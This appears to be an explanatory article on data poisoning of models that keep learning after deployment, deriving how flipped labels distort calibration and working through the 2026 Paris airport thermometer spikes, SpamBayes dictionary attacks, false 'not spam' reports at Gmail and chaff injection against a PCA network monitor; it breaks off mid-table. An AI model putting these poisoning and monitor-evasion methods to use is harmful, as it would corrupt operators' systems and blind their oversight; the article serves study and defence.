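# Data poisoning of models that keep learning: how corrupted ground-truth feeds degrade calibration

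## How a deployed model learns from outside feeds, and what calibration means

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Many models keep learning after deployment, unlike the textbook target of poisoning, which is trained once on a fixed dataset. A spam filter retrains on the messages its users mark as junk, and a lender's risk model retrains on repayment records from a credit bureau. A feed is an outside source that keeps supplying a deployed model with inputs, outcomes or both. The model's operator rarely has anything better to check the feed against, so in practice the operator treats its contents as the truth.

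If someone tampers with the feed, or its records become inaccurate by accident, the model learns the errors too. These errors damage its probabilities more easily than its yes-or-no answers, which may stay almost as accurate as before. A lender relies on "20% risk of default" to mean that about one in five such borrowers will default, and after enough bad records it no longer does. The operator may not notice, because the usual check compares the model's probabilities with outcomes from the same feed.

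### The loop and where tampering enters

A model that changes continually as data arrive is an online learner. Suppose the lender runs one. The cycle has five steps.

1. An application comes in, and the model gives a probability of default, say 20%.
2. The lender acts on it: grants the loan, refuses it or raises the interest rate.
3. Months later the credit bureau reports whether the borrower defaulted. This record is the label, the outcome on which the model trains and on which the operator scores it. It can differ from what really happened.
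4. The model updates to fit the new label a little better.
5. A dashboard compares recent probabilities with recent labels and shows the operator how well they agree.

The lender's decision affects who gets a loan, so the model's outputs affect the data it later learns from. This is called a feedback loop, a term that also covers systems that update a model using users' reports on its outputs.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) starts from the standard update, in which each new example moves the model's weights by one small step: new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient. The gradient is the direction in which the model's error on that example, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small, grows fastest. The learning rate sets the length of the step. The rule never undoes an earlier step, so every later version of the model builds on the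 weights that a bad label changed. The order of the examples also affects the result, so an attacker who knows the order can time bad examples to do the most harm.

Tampering in this cycle can affect the inputs, the labels, the choice of which cases get a label, and the monitoring data. A loan broker alters inputs by inflating the stated income of clients likely to default. The labels remain correct, but the model learns a false correlation between high income and default. A bribed clerk at the bureau alters labels by recording defaults as repayments. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides poisoning attacks into those that change labels, those that change inputs, and those that change both or fabricate whole records. It identifies web scraping and third-party data vendors as ways for poisoned data to enter.

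Selection is harder to fit into the official definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Someone who only withholds records does neither, but can still distort the feed. If 20 of 100 borrowers default and half of those defaults never reach the bureau, the feed holds 90 correct records but shows a default rate of 11% instead of 20%. A lender's own refusals also select which outcomes are recorded, though without malice, because an applicant who gets no loan can neither repay nor default.

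Operators act on the monitoring data, so if the dashboard takes its outcomes from the corrupted feed, they can approve a model that has gone wrong. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse, in which an attacker pushes a monitored calibration score out of its normal range so that the operator pulls the model from service.

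NIST separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage, where the adversary alters the inputs to a finished model. In an online learner, the two stages overlap. An application that the model scores today becomes a training example once its label arrives, so an altered input can affect both that score and the model's later training.

### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the usual example, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 each should be correct. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For a yes-or-no event, one can instead check the probability of the event itself, as the examples below do.

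The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the comparison to one number. Put predictions with similar stated probabilities into the same bin, take the gap between stated and observed in each bin, and average the gaps by bin size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Say 60 borrowers have a stated risk of 20% and 15 of them (25%) default. Another 40 have a stated risk of 50% and 16 of them (40%) default. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Wide bins can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin.

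The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of default scores 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. Emde and colleagues note that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well the model separates likely events from unlikely ones. A change in the Brier score could therefore come from either part or both.

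A model can be poorly calibrated without having been tampered with. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than it was accurate on an ordinary, unattacked benchmark. Calibration can also worsen while accuracy stays the same. Emde and colleagues raised one standard classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its answers, by slightly altering the images at prediction time. This was not poisoning, because they left the training data alone.

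Both scores depend on where the outcomes come from. Measured calibration uses the labels that the feed supplies, while true calibration uses what really happened. An operator who has only the feed can compute only measured calibration.

### What a model learns from flipped labels

Let p be the true probability of the event in some group of similar cases. Let a be the share of real events that the feed records as non-events, and b the share of non-events that it records as events. These are the flip rates. A label of "event" can come about in two ways: the event happens and the feed gets it right, with probability (1 − a)p, or nothing happens and the feed records an event anyway, with probability b(1 − p). The frequency of event labels, q, is the sum:

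q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general form of this, in which flip rates may differ from case to case. They require a + b to be below 1. If a + b equals 1, the formula gives q = b for every p, so the labels carry no information about the event. If a + b is above 1, the order reverses and the model ranks safe borrowers as risky.

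The model ends up at q because that value minimises its average penalty in training. Suppose it states a probability s for the group, and training penalises squared error. The average penalty on the labels is then q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², which is lowest at s = q. Logarithmic loss, the most common choice for neural networks, has its minimum at the same place. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) covers the whole class of "strictly proper" losses, whose average penalty is lowest only when the stated probability equals the real one. Developers choose these losses to get trustworthy probabilities, but when the labels are corrupted, the same property leads a sufficiently flexible model to the frequencies in the feed.

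The error in the learned probability is q − p = b − (a + b)p, which is zero at p = b/(a + b). The model underestimates true risks above that point and overestimates those below it.

In an invented example, two groups of equal size have true risks of 0.9 and 0.1, and a = b = 0.1. The model's outputs settle at 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 for the first group and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 for the second. The table compares this model with one that still outputs the correct probabilities, with each scored both ways.

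| Stated probabilities | Scored against | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 (correct) | what happened | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 (correct) | the feed's labels | 82% | 0.08 | 0.1540 |
| 0.82 and 0.18 (learned) | what happened | 90% | 0.08 | 0.0964 |
| 0.82 and 0.18 (learned) | the feed's labels | 82% | 0 | 0.1476 |

The model that learned from the corrupted feed still predicts "event" for the high-risk group and "no event" for the low-risk group, so its true accuracy stays at 90%. The dashboard understates accuracy at 82%, because a tenth of the labels are wrong, and overstates calibration, with a measured ECE of 0 against a true ECE of 0.08. An operator who used the feed's labels to choose between the two models would pick the miscalibrated one, on both ECE and the Brier score. Even with clean labels, a test that compared only overall averages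 would miss the miscalibration, because the average stated probability and the true event rate are both 50%.

The error of 0.08 harms some decisions but not others. Olmin and Lindsten prove that equal flip rates leave the most probable answer unchanged, and a small network they trained with a flip rate of 0.2 still scored 98.4% on clean test data, against 99.2% for one trained on clean labels. But few decisions depend on which answer is more probable, and Menon and colleagues show that 50% is the only decision threshold that equal flip rates leave unchanged. With a = b = 0.1, a lender who refuses loans at a stated risk of 20% would refuse borrowers whose true risk is as low as 12.5%.

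One-sided errors act differently. Suppose three in ten defaults go unrecorded and no false ones are recorded, so a = 0.3 and b = 0. Then q = 0.7p, and the model underestimates every risk by 30% in relative terms, learning a true 20% as 14%. These errors can also change the most probable answer. A true risk of 60% becomes 42%, so the model's answer changes from "default" to "no default".

Measurements support the distinction between the two kinds of calibration. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, trained classifiers on the original labels of four tabular datasets, then simulated two to four annotators per case who got labels wrong at fixed rates. They recalibrated the classifiers on the annotators' average answer, using three standard methods for adjusting a finished model's probabilities, and measured the true ECE against the original labels.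 It rose in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and method and barely changed in the other. On the HMDA dataset, it rose from 0.064 to 0.153 under temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences using a single factor.

A second test used photographs that three people had each labelled, with no artificial errors added. Recalibration is the routine remedy for poor calibration. Here, recalibrating to the people's average answer cut the measured ECE, the score an operator would normally see, from 0.028 to 0.0045, but the ECE against the benchmark's reference labels got worse. This was a small pilot, and the reference labels are only the benchmark's best guess at the truth.

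### Poisoning, random noise and drift

In the derivation, accidental and deliberate label errors with the same flip rates produce the same q. Official documents nevertheless distinguish between the two. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in four countries, treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks, and warns that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or by intent. It also advises operators to verify and validate again each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

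Unlike someone making careless errors, an attacker can choose to put all the flips on one group of borrowers, or to wait until few other labels are coming in. Collecting more labels does not protect against either tactic. It reduces the random scatter around q, but as Hanada and Futami note, a larger sample generally leaves the bias in place, so the operator becomes more certain of the wrong number.

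Drift is a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and it can happen without an attacker. In the simplest case p itself changes, as when a recession ends and the high-risk group's true default rate falls from 0.9 to 0.82. A model should then lower its predictions to match the labels. But the same label frequency of 0.82 could also come from an unchanged risk of 0.9 with flip rates of 0.1 in both directions, or with about 9% of defaults recorded as non-defaults and no other errors. If the operator knows a and b, inverting the formula gives the true rate, p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b), but a and b cannot in general be estimated from one stream of labels. Estimating them takes a second source of evidence, such as audit labels, which are a small sample of outcomes that the operator verifies independently of the feed.

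### How fast the error comes in and goes out

The simplest online learner keeps a running average for each group. If each new label has a weight of 0.01, the update is new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (label − old estimate), a special case of the update described earlier. Each update closes, on average, 1% of the distance to the current label frequency, so 0.99ⁿ of the distance remains after n labels. Half of any error in that frequency therefore enters the estimate after about 69 updates, and 90% after about 230.

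The table follows the high-risk group from the example (true risk 0.9, corrupted label frequency 0.82), again using illustrative averages. The measured gap is the difference between the model's current output and the frequency in the labels arriving at that point. The lower half of the table assumes the model had fully learned the error before anyone cleaned the feed.

| Moment | Output | True gap | Measured gap |
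|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering starts | 0.900 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 69 labels later | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 230 labels later | 0.828 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Feed cleaned | 0.820 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 69 labels later | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 230 labels later | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

During the attack, the two gaps move in opposite directions. The dashboard alarm goes off at the start, while the model is still right, and stops as the model becomes wrong. To the operator, this looks exactly like ordinary drift that the model has adapted to. Repairing the feed sets off the alarm again, so an operator who relies only on the dashboard might conclude that the repair broke something.

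Recovery takes as many labels as absorption did. The time this takes depends on the feed. A spam filter may receive 69 labels in a minute, while a small lender may need a year. The early stages are also hard to detect because individual labels make the estimate jitter. In this example, the jitter has a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, not far below the error of 0.04 at the halfway mark.

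A learner that weights its whole history equally recovers more slowly after the corruption stops. After 1,000 clean labels and 1,000 corrupted ones, its error is half what it would be if every label were corrupted. It needs another 8,000 clean labels to reduce that to a tenth of the full error.

### Where the formula stops holding

One of the arithmetic's two main assumptions is that the flip rates are constant across the cases to which a single a and b apply. If they vary, the formula still holds case by case, but the errors no longer simply squeeze the whole scale towards one point. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* (2022) extends the formula to many classes with case-dependent rates, and argues that the damage depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are. Measuring calibration requires less information about the errors than training does.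 *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects ECE for evenly spread errors using only the average error rate within each bin, without identifying which labels are wrong. That average still has to be obtained, and an attacker has every reason to make it misleading.

The correction also works less well at high error rates. When 40% of the labels in each class are flipped, 1 − a − b is 0.2, so the labels show only a fifth of the true difference between risky and safe cases, and correcting for this multiplies random error by five. In tests of *LWCal* (2026), a method for recalibrating classifiers on partly wrong labels, recalibration helped at error rates of 10% to 30%, but at 40% the classifier had the best logarithmic loss without recalibration.

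The other assumption is that the learner is just flexible enough to fit the frequencies in the feed. A model too simple to tell two groups apart will spread one group's corruption over both. A very large model can memorize individual labels instead of learning their frequencies. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks for hundreds of passes over images of handwritten digits with 30% or 50% of the labels scrambled. The networks eventually reproduced nearly every wrong label, so their outputs no longer tracked q.

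Real feeds violate both assumptions, and feedback loops violate the formula's more basic assumption that the model does not affect p. When a hospital treats the patients its model flags, it lowers their risk. The later record of a patient who did well is accurate, but the model learns from it to underestimate the risk of similar patients who go untreated.

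## The Paris airport thermometer, April 2026

On two evenings in April 2026, the official thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris showed the temperature jump by several degrees and then fall back. Each jump set the day's recorded high and paid off for someone who had bet on that high on Polymarket, a website where users trade contracts on real-world events. Météo-France, the national weather service that runs the station, suspects tampering and has gone to the police, but nobody has publicly proved it. The apparent aim was to win bets rather than to mislead a model, but automated weather forecasts often use readings from stations like this one to correct their errors, so a false reading gives them a wrong label.

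### The readings and the money

On 6 April, the recorded temperature jumped from 64°F to 70°F (about 18 °C to 21 °C) at 7 p.m. and fell slowly over the next hour, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, which uses Météo-France's data. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) give a higher peak of 22 °C in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, and Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) describes a rise of about 4 °C in 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C.

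The jump on 15 April was sharper. The temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and dropped to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The Spokesman-Review places the rise between 9 and 9:30 p.m. and reports that the reading was back at its starting level half an hour later.

Polymarket's Paris contracts paid out on the highest temperature that this one station recorded during the day. A share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as the market's probability for that outcome. Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo* reports that shortly before 6 p.m. on 6 April, the price implied a 95% probability that 18 °C would stand as the high. After the spike, an account only a few days old collected more than $14,000.

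On 15 April, a trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The Straits Times describes it as a bet that the day's high would not be 18 °C. The two sums imply an average price of about half a cent a share, or a market probability of less than 1% for any other high. Antena 3 reports that the probability of 22 °C rose from 0.1% to 95% within 30 minutes. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's total was more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month.

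Météo-France told DL News that it filed its complaint because of "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor's data. The alleged offence is tampering with an automated data processing system, which under French law carries up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine. On 19 April, Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts on readings from another airport, Le Bourget. According to Ta Nea, citing the French broadcaster BFMTV, Polymarket neither announced the change nor reversed the payouts.

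The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, still said in July that sensors "may have been hacked". The regulator cited the incident among its reasons for ordering internet providers to block Polymarket's website, and Polymarket (2026) has promised to challenge the decision in France. No arrest, charge or official finding about the cause has become public.

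### What each clue can establish

The best-known explanation, that someone pointed a hair dryer at the sensor, started as speculation among weather enthusiasts online. Others suggested a lighter. Travel Extra's headline, *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG*, presents the hair dryer as confirmed, but the Météo-France statement quoted in the article mentions no device. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company and used to work at Météo-France, told reporters that the precision of the second spike suggested a calibrated portable heater. Travel Extra also quotes Sébastien Brana of Infoclimat, a French weather association, who gave a more innocent explanation. He said work on the station's shelter had caused aberrant readings, though it is unclear which readings he meant. Maintenance could easily explain one spike, but it is a less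 plausible explanation for two that both coincided with profitable bets.

The temperatures themselves were unremarkable. data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* for the station lists an average April high of 15.8 °C and an April record of 28.6 °C. The month was also 2.3 °C warmer than normal across France, according to DRAAF Grand Est's *Bilan climatique d'avril 2026* (2026). An automatic check that rejects only impossible values would have accepted 21.9 °C.

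The readings aroused suspicion because they changed so quickly. Hallali had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings, and it did so on 6 April. This kind of alert needs only the station's own data, but the data must be recorded every few minutes because daily highs do not show the jump. The alert also cannot distinguish a heater from a real gust of warm air.

Readings from other stations can help show whether a temperature rise was real. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain transactions, found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April rise. Le Bourget airport is about 9 km away, based on the coordinates in its *Fiche climatologique* on data.gouv.fr. The comparison counts as evidence only if the second station has its own sensor, out of the suspected attacker's reach. The investigator also needs to know how much the two stations' temperatures normally differ at that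 hour, since a local shower or breeze can cool one and miss the other.

Hallali also noticed that humidity fell abruptly during the second spike. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without changing its moisture lowers its relative humidity. Warming it from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C lowers relative humidity by about 27%, for example from 60% to 44%. The drop therefore suggests that something warmed the air around the instruments, because a faulty thermometer or an edited temperature record would not have affected a separate humidity sensor. But natural warming lowers relative humidity too. A new mass of warm air usually brings a different amount of moisture and often a change in the wind, so an investigator would want dew point (which tracks how much moisture the air holds) and wind records, ideally from several stations.

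The timing of the second spike was also odd, because it came after sunset and temperatures normally peak in the afternoon. A warm front can cause a late maximum, so we would need that evening's weather map to tell whether a front caused this one. DRAAF Grand Est describes the month as dominated by persistent high pressure and very calm weather, which makes a front less likely but does not rule one out on a particular night.

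The betting is evidence from outside the weather network, and its value depends on timing. Heavy trading after a surprising reading proves little, because traders rush to act on the news. A purchase just before the reading is more suspicious, and Ta Nea reports that Bubblemaps found one on 15 April. According to NPR, that bet was also 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account. Still, with so many contracts on the site, some long shots win honestly. An investigator would need to compare time-stamped trades with the minute-by-minute readings, and to see the trader's losing bets as well as the winning one. Even then, the trades would point to a motive but wouldn't show how anyone raised the reading.

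Infoclimat members flagged the first spike the same evening, but the theories they discussed included user error. After the second spike, they concentrated on the bets.

### What a self-correcting forecast would learn

A weather model may run consistently too warm or too cold at a particular place, for instance because its map smooths out a hill. A forecaster can compensate by adding a correction that follows recent errors:

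new correction = 0.9 × old correction + 0.1 × (recorded high − raw forecast)

Suppose the raw forecast for 15 April was exactly right at 18.8 °C, and the correction was zero. The recorded temperature was 21.9 °C, which looks like an error of 3.1 °C, so the correction becomes 0.31 °C and the next forecast is too warm by that amount. If the later readings are sound, the correction shrinks by a tenth each day, and about half of it remains after a week. If the forecast had also learned from the 6 April spike, and that spike had inflated the high by 3 °C, the correction after 15 April would be about 0.43 °C instead of 0.31 °C.

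A shift of a third of a degree matters more when the forecast has to state probabilities. Suppose the correct forecast for the next day is a bell curve centred on 19 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The false reading moves the centre to 19.31 °C. The damage is worse if the system also learns how large its errors tend to be. Updating the error variance with the same weight of 0.1 raises it from 2.25 to 2.99, which raises the standard deviation from 1.5 °C to 1.73 °C.

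| Forecast for the next day | Chance of 20 °C or more | Chance of 22 °C or more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 2.3% |
| Centre shifted by 0.31 °C | 32% | 3.6% |
| Centre shifted and spread widened | 34% | 6.0% |

The forecast now puts the chance of a 22 °C day at more than twice its real value because of one reading that lasted a few minutes. The relative error is larger for rarer events, and rare events are often what parametric insurance covers. This insurance pays when a measurement crosses a set threshold, without proof of loss. Hallali was watching the station because his company certifies such policies for clients there.

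The forecast in this example is invented. No report shows that a real model learned from the April readings, and forecasters may have discarded them. Their effect on the calibration of any deployed forecast is therefore unknown.

### Forecasting the air or the record

A forecaster who wants to predict the air temperature is right to discard the readings. Airports need such forecasts to work out take-off distances and climb rates. But a Polymarket trader would have been wrong to discard the readings, because the contract paid on the official temperature, regardless of the true one. On 15 April, the official temperature was 22 °C.

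Let p be the probability that the air reaches 22 °C, and t the probability that someone pushes the reading to 22 °C on a day when the air stays cooler. The probability that the record shows 22 °C or more is p + t(1 − p), which is the flip-rate formula with b = t and a = 0. If p is 0.1% and t is 2%, this probability is about 2.1%. A forecaster scored or paid on the record does best by stating 2.1%, which is 21 times the real chance that the air reaches 22 °C.

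A forecaster who is paid according to the recorded temperature has a reason to predict tampering. Useful inputs would include how easily a stranger can reach the sensor and how much money depends on its readings. If tampering were common enough to leave a pattern in the labels, a model trained on settled contracts could learn to predict some of it without anyone intending that. The model would then be badly calibrated for the actual weather, even though it was well calibrated for how the contracts settle.

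The market also affects t. The more certain traders are of one outcome, the cheaper shares in the others become, and the more a successful tamperer earns. On 15 April, $119 bought a payout of over $21,000. Had the market given a 10% chance to a high other than 18 °C, the same stake would have returned $1,190. The traders' near-certainty was a reasonable weather forecast, but it also created a large reward for anyone who could falsify the record.

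The record used to settle a contract can differ from what the instrument measured, even without tampering. On 15 April, traders treated a high of 18 °C as almost certain although the station had already reached 18.8 °C, which would round to 19. The contract evidently used a coarser record than the station's most detailed readings.

The move to Le Bourget changed the label again. The average April high there is 16.1 °C, against 15.8 °C at Charles de Gaulle. A forecaster of Polymarket's "Paris" temperature would have to raise its predictions by about 0.3 °C, which is almost exactly the error that the false reading introduced into the invented forecast above, but this time the change would be correct and permanent. Critics quoted by Ta Nea pointed out that the move did not remove the underlying weakness, because the contracts still depend on a single data provider.

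### Rain gauges in Colorado

People tampered with weather records for money long before online markets existed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska cites an 1871 report of speculators who blocked pipes to win bets on rainfall. In the 1920s, gamblers offered American weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers.

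A fraud against US federal crop insurance lasted longer than the Paris spikes. The government backs policies for grazing land that pay when the estimated rainfall in an area falls below a chosen share of its long-run average. The policyholder does not have to show that any grass died. In 2016 and 2017, conspirators covered or damaged official rain gauges in south-eastern Colorado and western Kansas so that the gauges would record too little rain. Two ranchers later pleaded guilty, so the tampering, unlike in Paris, is an established fact.

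Lasting tampering distorts a self-correcting forecast more than a brief spike of the same size. If each new reading has a weight of 0.1, a gauge that always reads low by the same amount passes on 96% of its error within 30 readings, while a single false reading passes on 10%. A blocked gauge is also harder to spot than a thermometer that jumps 5 °C after dark, because in a dry region it looks like a dry spell. It is unknown whether any forecasting model learned from the Colorado gauges or, if one did, how that affected its calibration.

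## Spam filters and network monitors that retrain on incoming traffic

Spammers and network intruders have a direct reason to corrupt security models, which are built to stop them. They can do so because security software has to retrain often as mail and network traffic change, and much of its training data comes from strangers. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how an attacker could exploit this. Large mail providers now run more complex filters, but the early models were simple enough to follow step by step.

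### How ordinary words come to look like spam

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that splits each message into tokens, mostly words and parts of web addresses, and scores each token by counting the labelled messages that contain it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to turn this counting against the user. Suppose the training set holds N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and that N_S(w) and N_H(w) of these contain the word w. Then:

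raw score of w = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

This is the share of spam among messages containing the word, adjusted as if spam and legitimate mail were equally common. The filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards 0.5, because a word seen once or twice is weak evidence. With the default settings given by Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, and with N(w) as the number of training messages that contain the word:

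final score of w = (0.5 + N(w) × raw score) / (1 + N(w))

The attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words. The user marks the messages as spam, the filter retrains on them, and the words' spam scores rise. In an invented example, the training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all three words in the table.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
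|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 2,500 | 1,000 and 1,101 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| agenda | 50 | 5 and 106 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| archivist | 2 | 0 and 101 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

For "agenda", the new raw score is 5,000 × 106 / (5,000 × 106 + 5,101 × 50), or about 0.675. The common word's score barely changes, while the rare word becomes a near-certain sign of spam. Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, but each appears in few future messages, so the attacker must corrupt a great many of them.

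The attack messages really are spam, so every label is correct and both flip rates are zero. The attacker has altered the inputs, and the filter has learned a false correlation between office vocabulary and spam. While the attack mail keeps arriving, 0.67 is about right for all mail containing "agenda", since about two in three such messages are spam, but it is far too high for the messages that the user wants to read.

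Nelson and colleagues measured the damage using a public collection of 92,189 messages built around emails from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on messages they had held back. Attack mail made up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums. A simulated ideal attack included every possible word.

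With 1% attack mail, or 101 messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein's later dissertation from the same group, gives 40%. The dictionary version did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The ideal attack soon led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam. The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort because it ignores message length. At 2%, the Usenet attack mail contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set.

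An attacker who knows something about a particular message can use far fewer words. A dishonest contractor, for example, could send the victim spam full of a rival's company and product names, so that the filter hides the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues simulated this against 20 target messages, sending 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of each target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

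These are all error rates. The study also reported word scores before and after the attack for three example messages, but it did not measure calibration or publish enough data to derive it. SpamBayes combines up to 150 of the most informative word scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between. The method uses significance tests that assume words occur independently, and Nelson could not find a standard probability model that would reproduce it. So even before an attack, a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of spam.

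### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before the filter learns from a new message, the operator trains two small copies of the filter, one with the message and one without, and compares their errors on held-out mail. If the message increases errors too much, the filter never trains on it. In the experiment, each copy trained on 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the researchers averaged the difference over five random draws.

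Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures rejected all the attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

The test on held-out mail failed against attacks on a particular message. These attacks aim to make the filter misclassify one future email, such as a rival's bid, and the held-out mail contains nothing like it. A larger held-out set would help only if it included similar messages.

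The test can also miss changes that distort the filter's probabilities. It counts only changed answers, so a training message that raises a legitimate email's score from 0.02 to 0.14 appears harmless because both scores are below the cut-off of 0.15. It also measures the effect of each message separately. The small training set makes that effect visible, but an attacker could spread the same harm over many messages whose individual effects are too small to fail the test.

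The researchers also tried leaving the attack mail in the training data and moving the cut-offs. If an attack raises all scores together, their order stays the same, so new cut-offs chosen on half of the training mail might still separate spam from legitimate mail. The new cut-offs did stop the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but even with 1% attack mail, almost all real spam was labelled "unsure". The attack had raised the scores and also mixed those of spam with those of legitimate mail, and no choice of cut-off can undo the mixing.

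### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

In the dictionary attack, the user labels everything correctly. An attacker who can get spam labelled as legitimate can reach the inbox more directly. Nelson tested messages that look harmless but share features, such as headers, with the attacker's later spam, so a user might label them legitimate in good faith. An attacker who controlled less than 10% of the training data got almost 90% of the later spam in front of the victim.

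Large mail services let users correct the filter, and spammers can open accounts and submit corrections too. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey by a Google security researcher, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

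This is label flipping, so the formula for flip rates applies. Suppose honest users label 1,000 messages of a certain type, and 950 are spam. Spammers then send 1,000 more spam messages of that type to accounts they control and report them all as legitimate. Of the 2,000 messages, 1,950 (97.5%) are now spam, but only 950 (47.5%) are labeled as spam. The share of spam recorded as legitimate, a, is 1,000/1,950, or about 51%, and b is zero. A filter that fits the labels would give this type of mail a 47.5% chance of being spam, and its calibration would be perfect when measured against those labels. If the service trained on ten million reports, only 0.01% of them would be false, so the overall share of spam in the labels would hardly change.

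Bursztein does not report whether any of the four attempts worked, and gives neither error rates nor probabilities, so the attempts' effect on Gmail's calibration is unknown outside Google. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, which makes it harder for one set of false labels to determine how a message is classified.

In his survey, Bursztein suggests limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data. If the service counted at most ten reports per account, the spammers in the example would need 100 accounts instead of one. This would make the attack more expensive but not impossible, since Bursztein also describes a busy black market in accounts, which limits on individual accounts have helped to create. He also advises against giving too much weight to mistakes that users report, although these labels would improve the filter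 most if the reports were honest.

### Changing what counts as normal traffic

Many network monitors use no labels that an attacker could corrupt. They learn a model of normal traffic and raise an alarm when new traffic deviates from it, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to change that model.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned a network monitor based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions can describe most of the ordinary variation. The monitor kept four directions, subtracted the part of each new measurement that lay along them, and raised an alarm if the remainder was large.

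The simulated attacker controls one junction of the network and plans to flood a particular route with traffic. During the week before the flood, the attacker sends useless traffic, called chaff, along that route in widely varying amounts. The route then accounts for more of the network's variation, so when the monitor retrains, its model of normal variation tilts towards that route. The later flood then looks more like an ordinary fluctuation. If the flood were initially at right angles to all four directions, tilting one of them by 60° towards it would halve the remainder, since cos 60° = 0.5.

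The researchers used measurements taken every five minutes from Abilene, an American research network with 12 junctions. The table gives the share of floods that the monitor missed and the share it detected.

| Chaff during training | Missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 96% |
| One week, 4% more traffic on the route's links | 8% | 92% |
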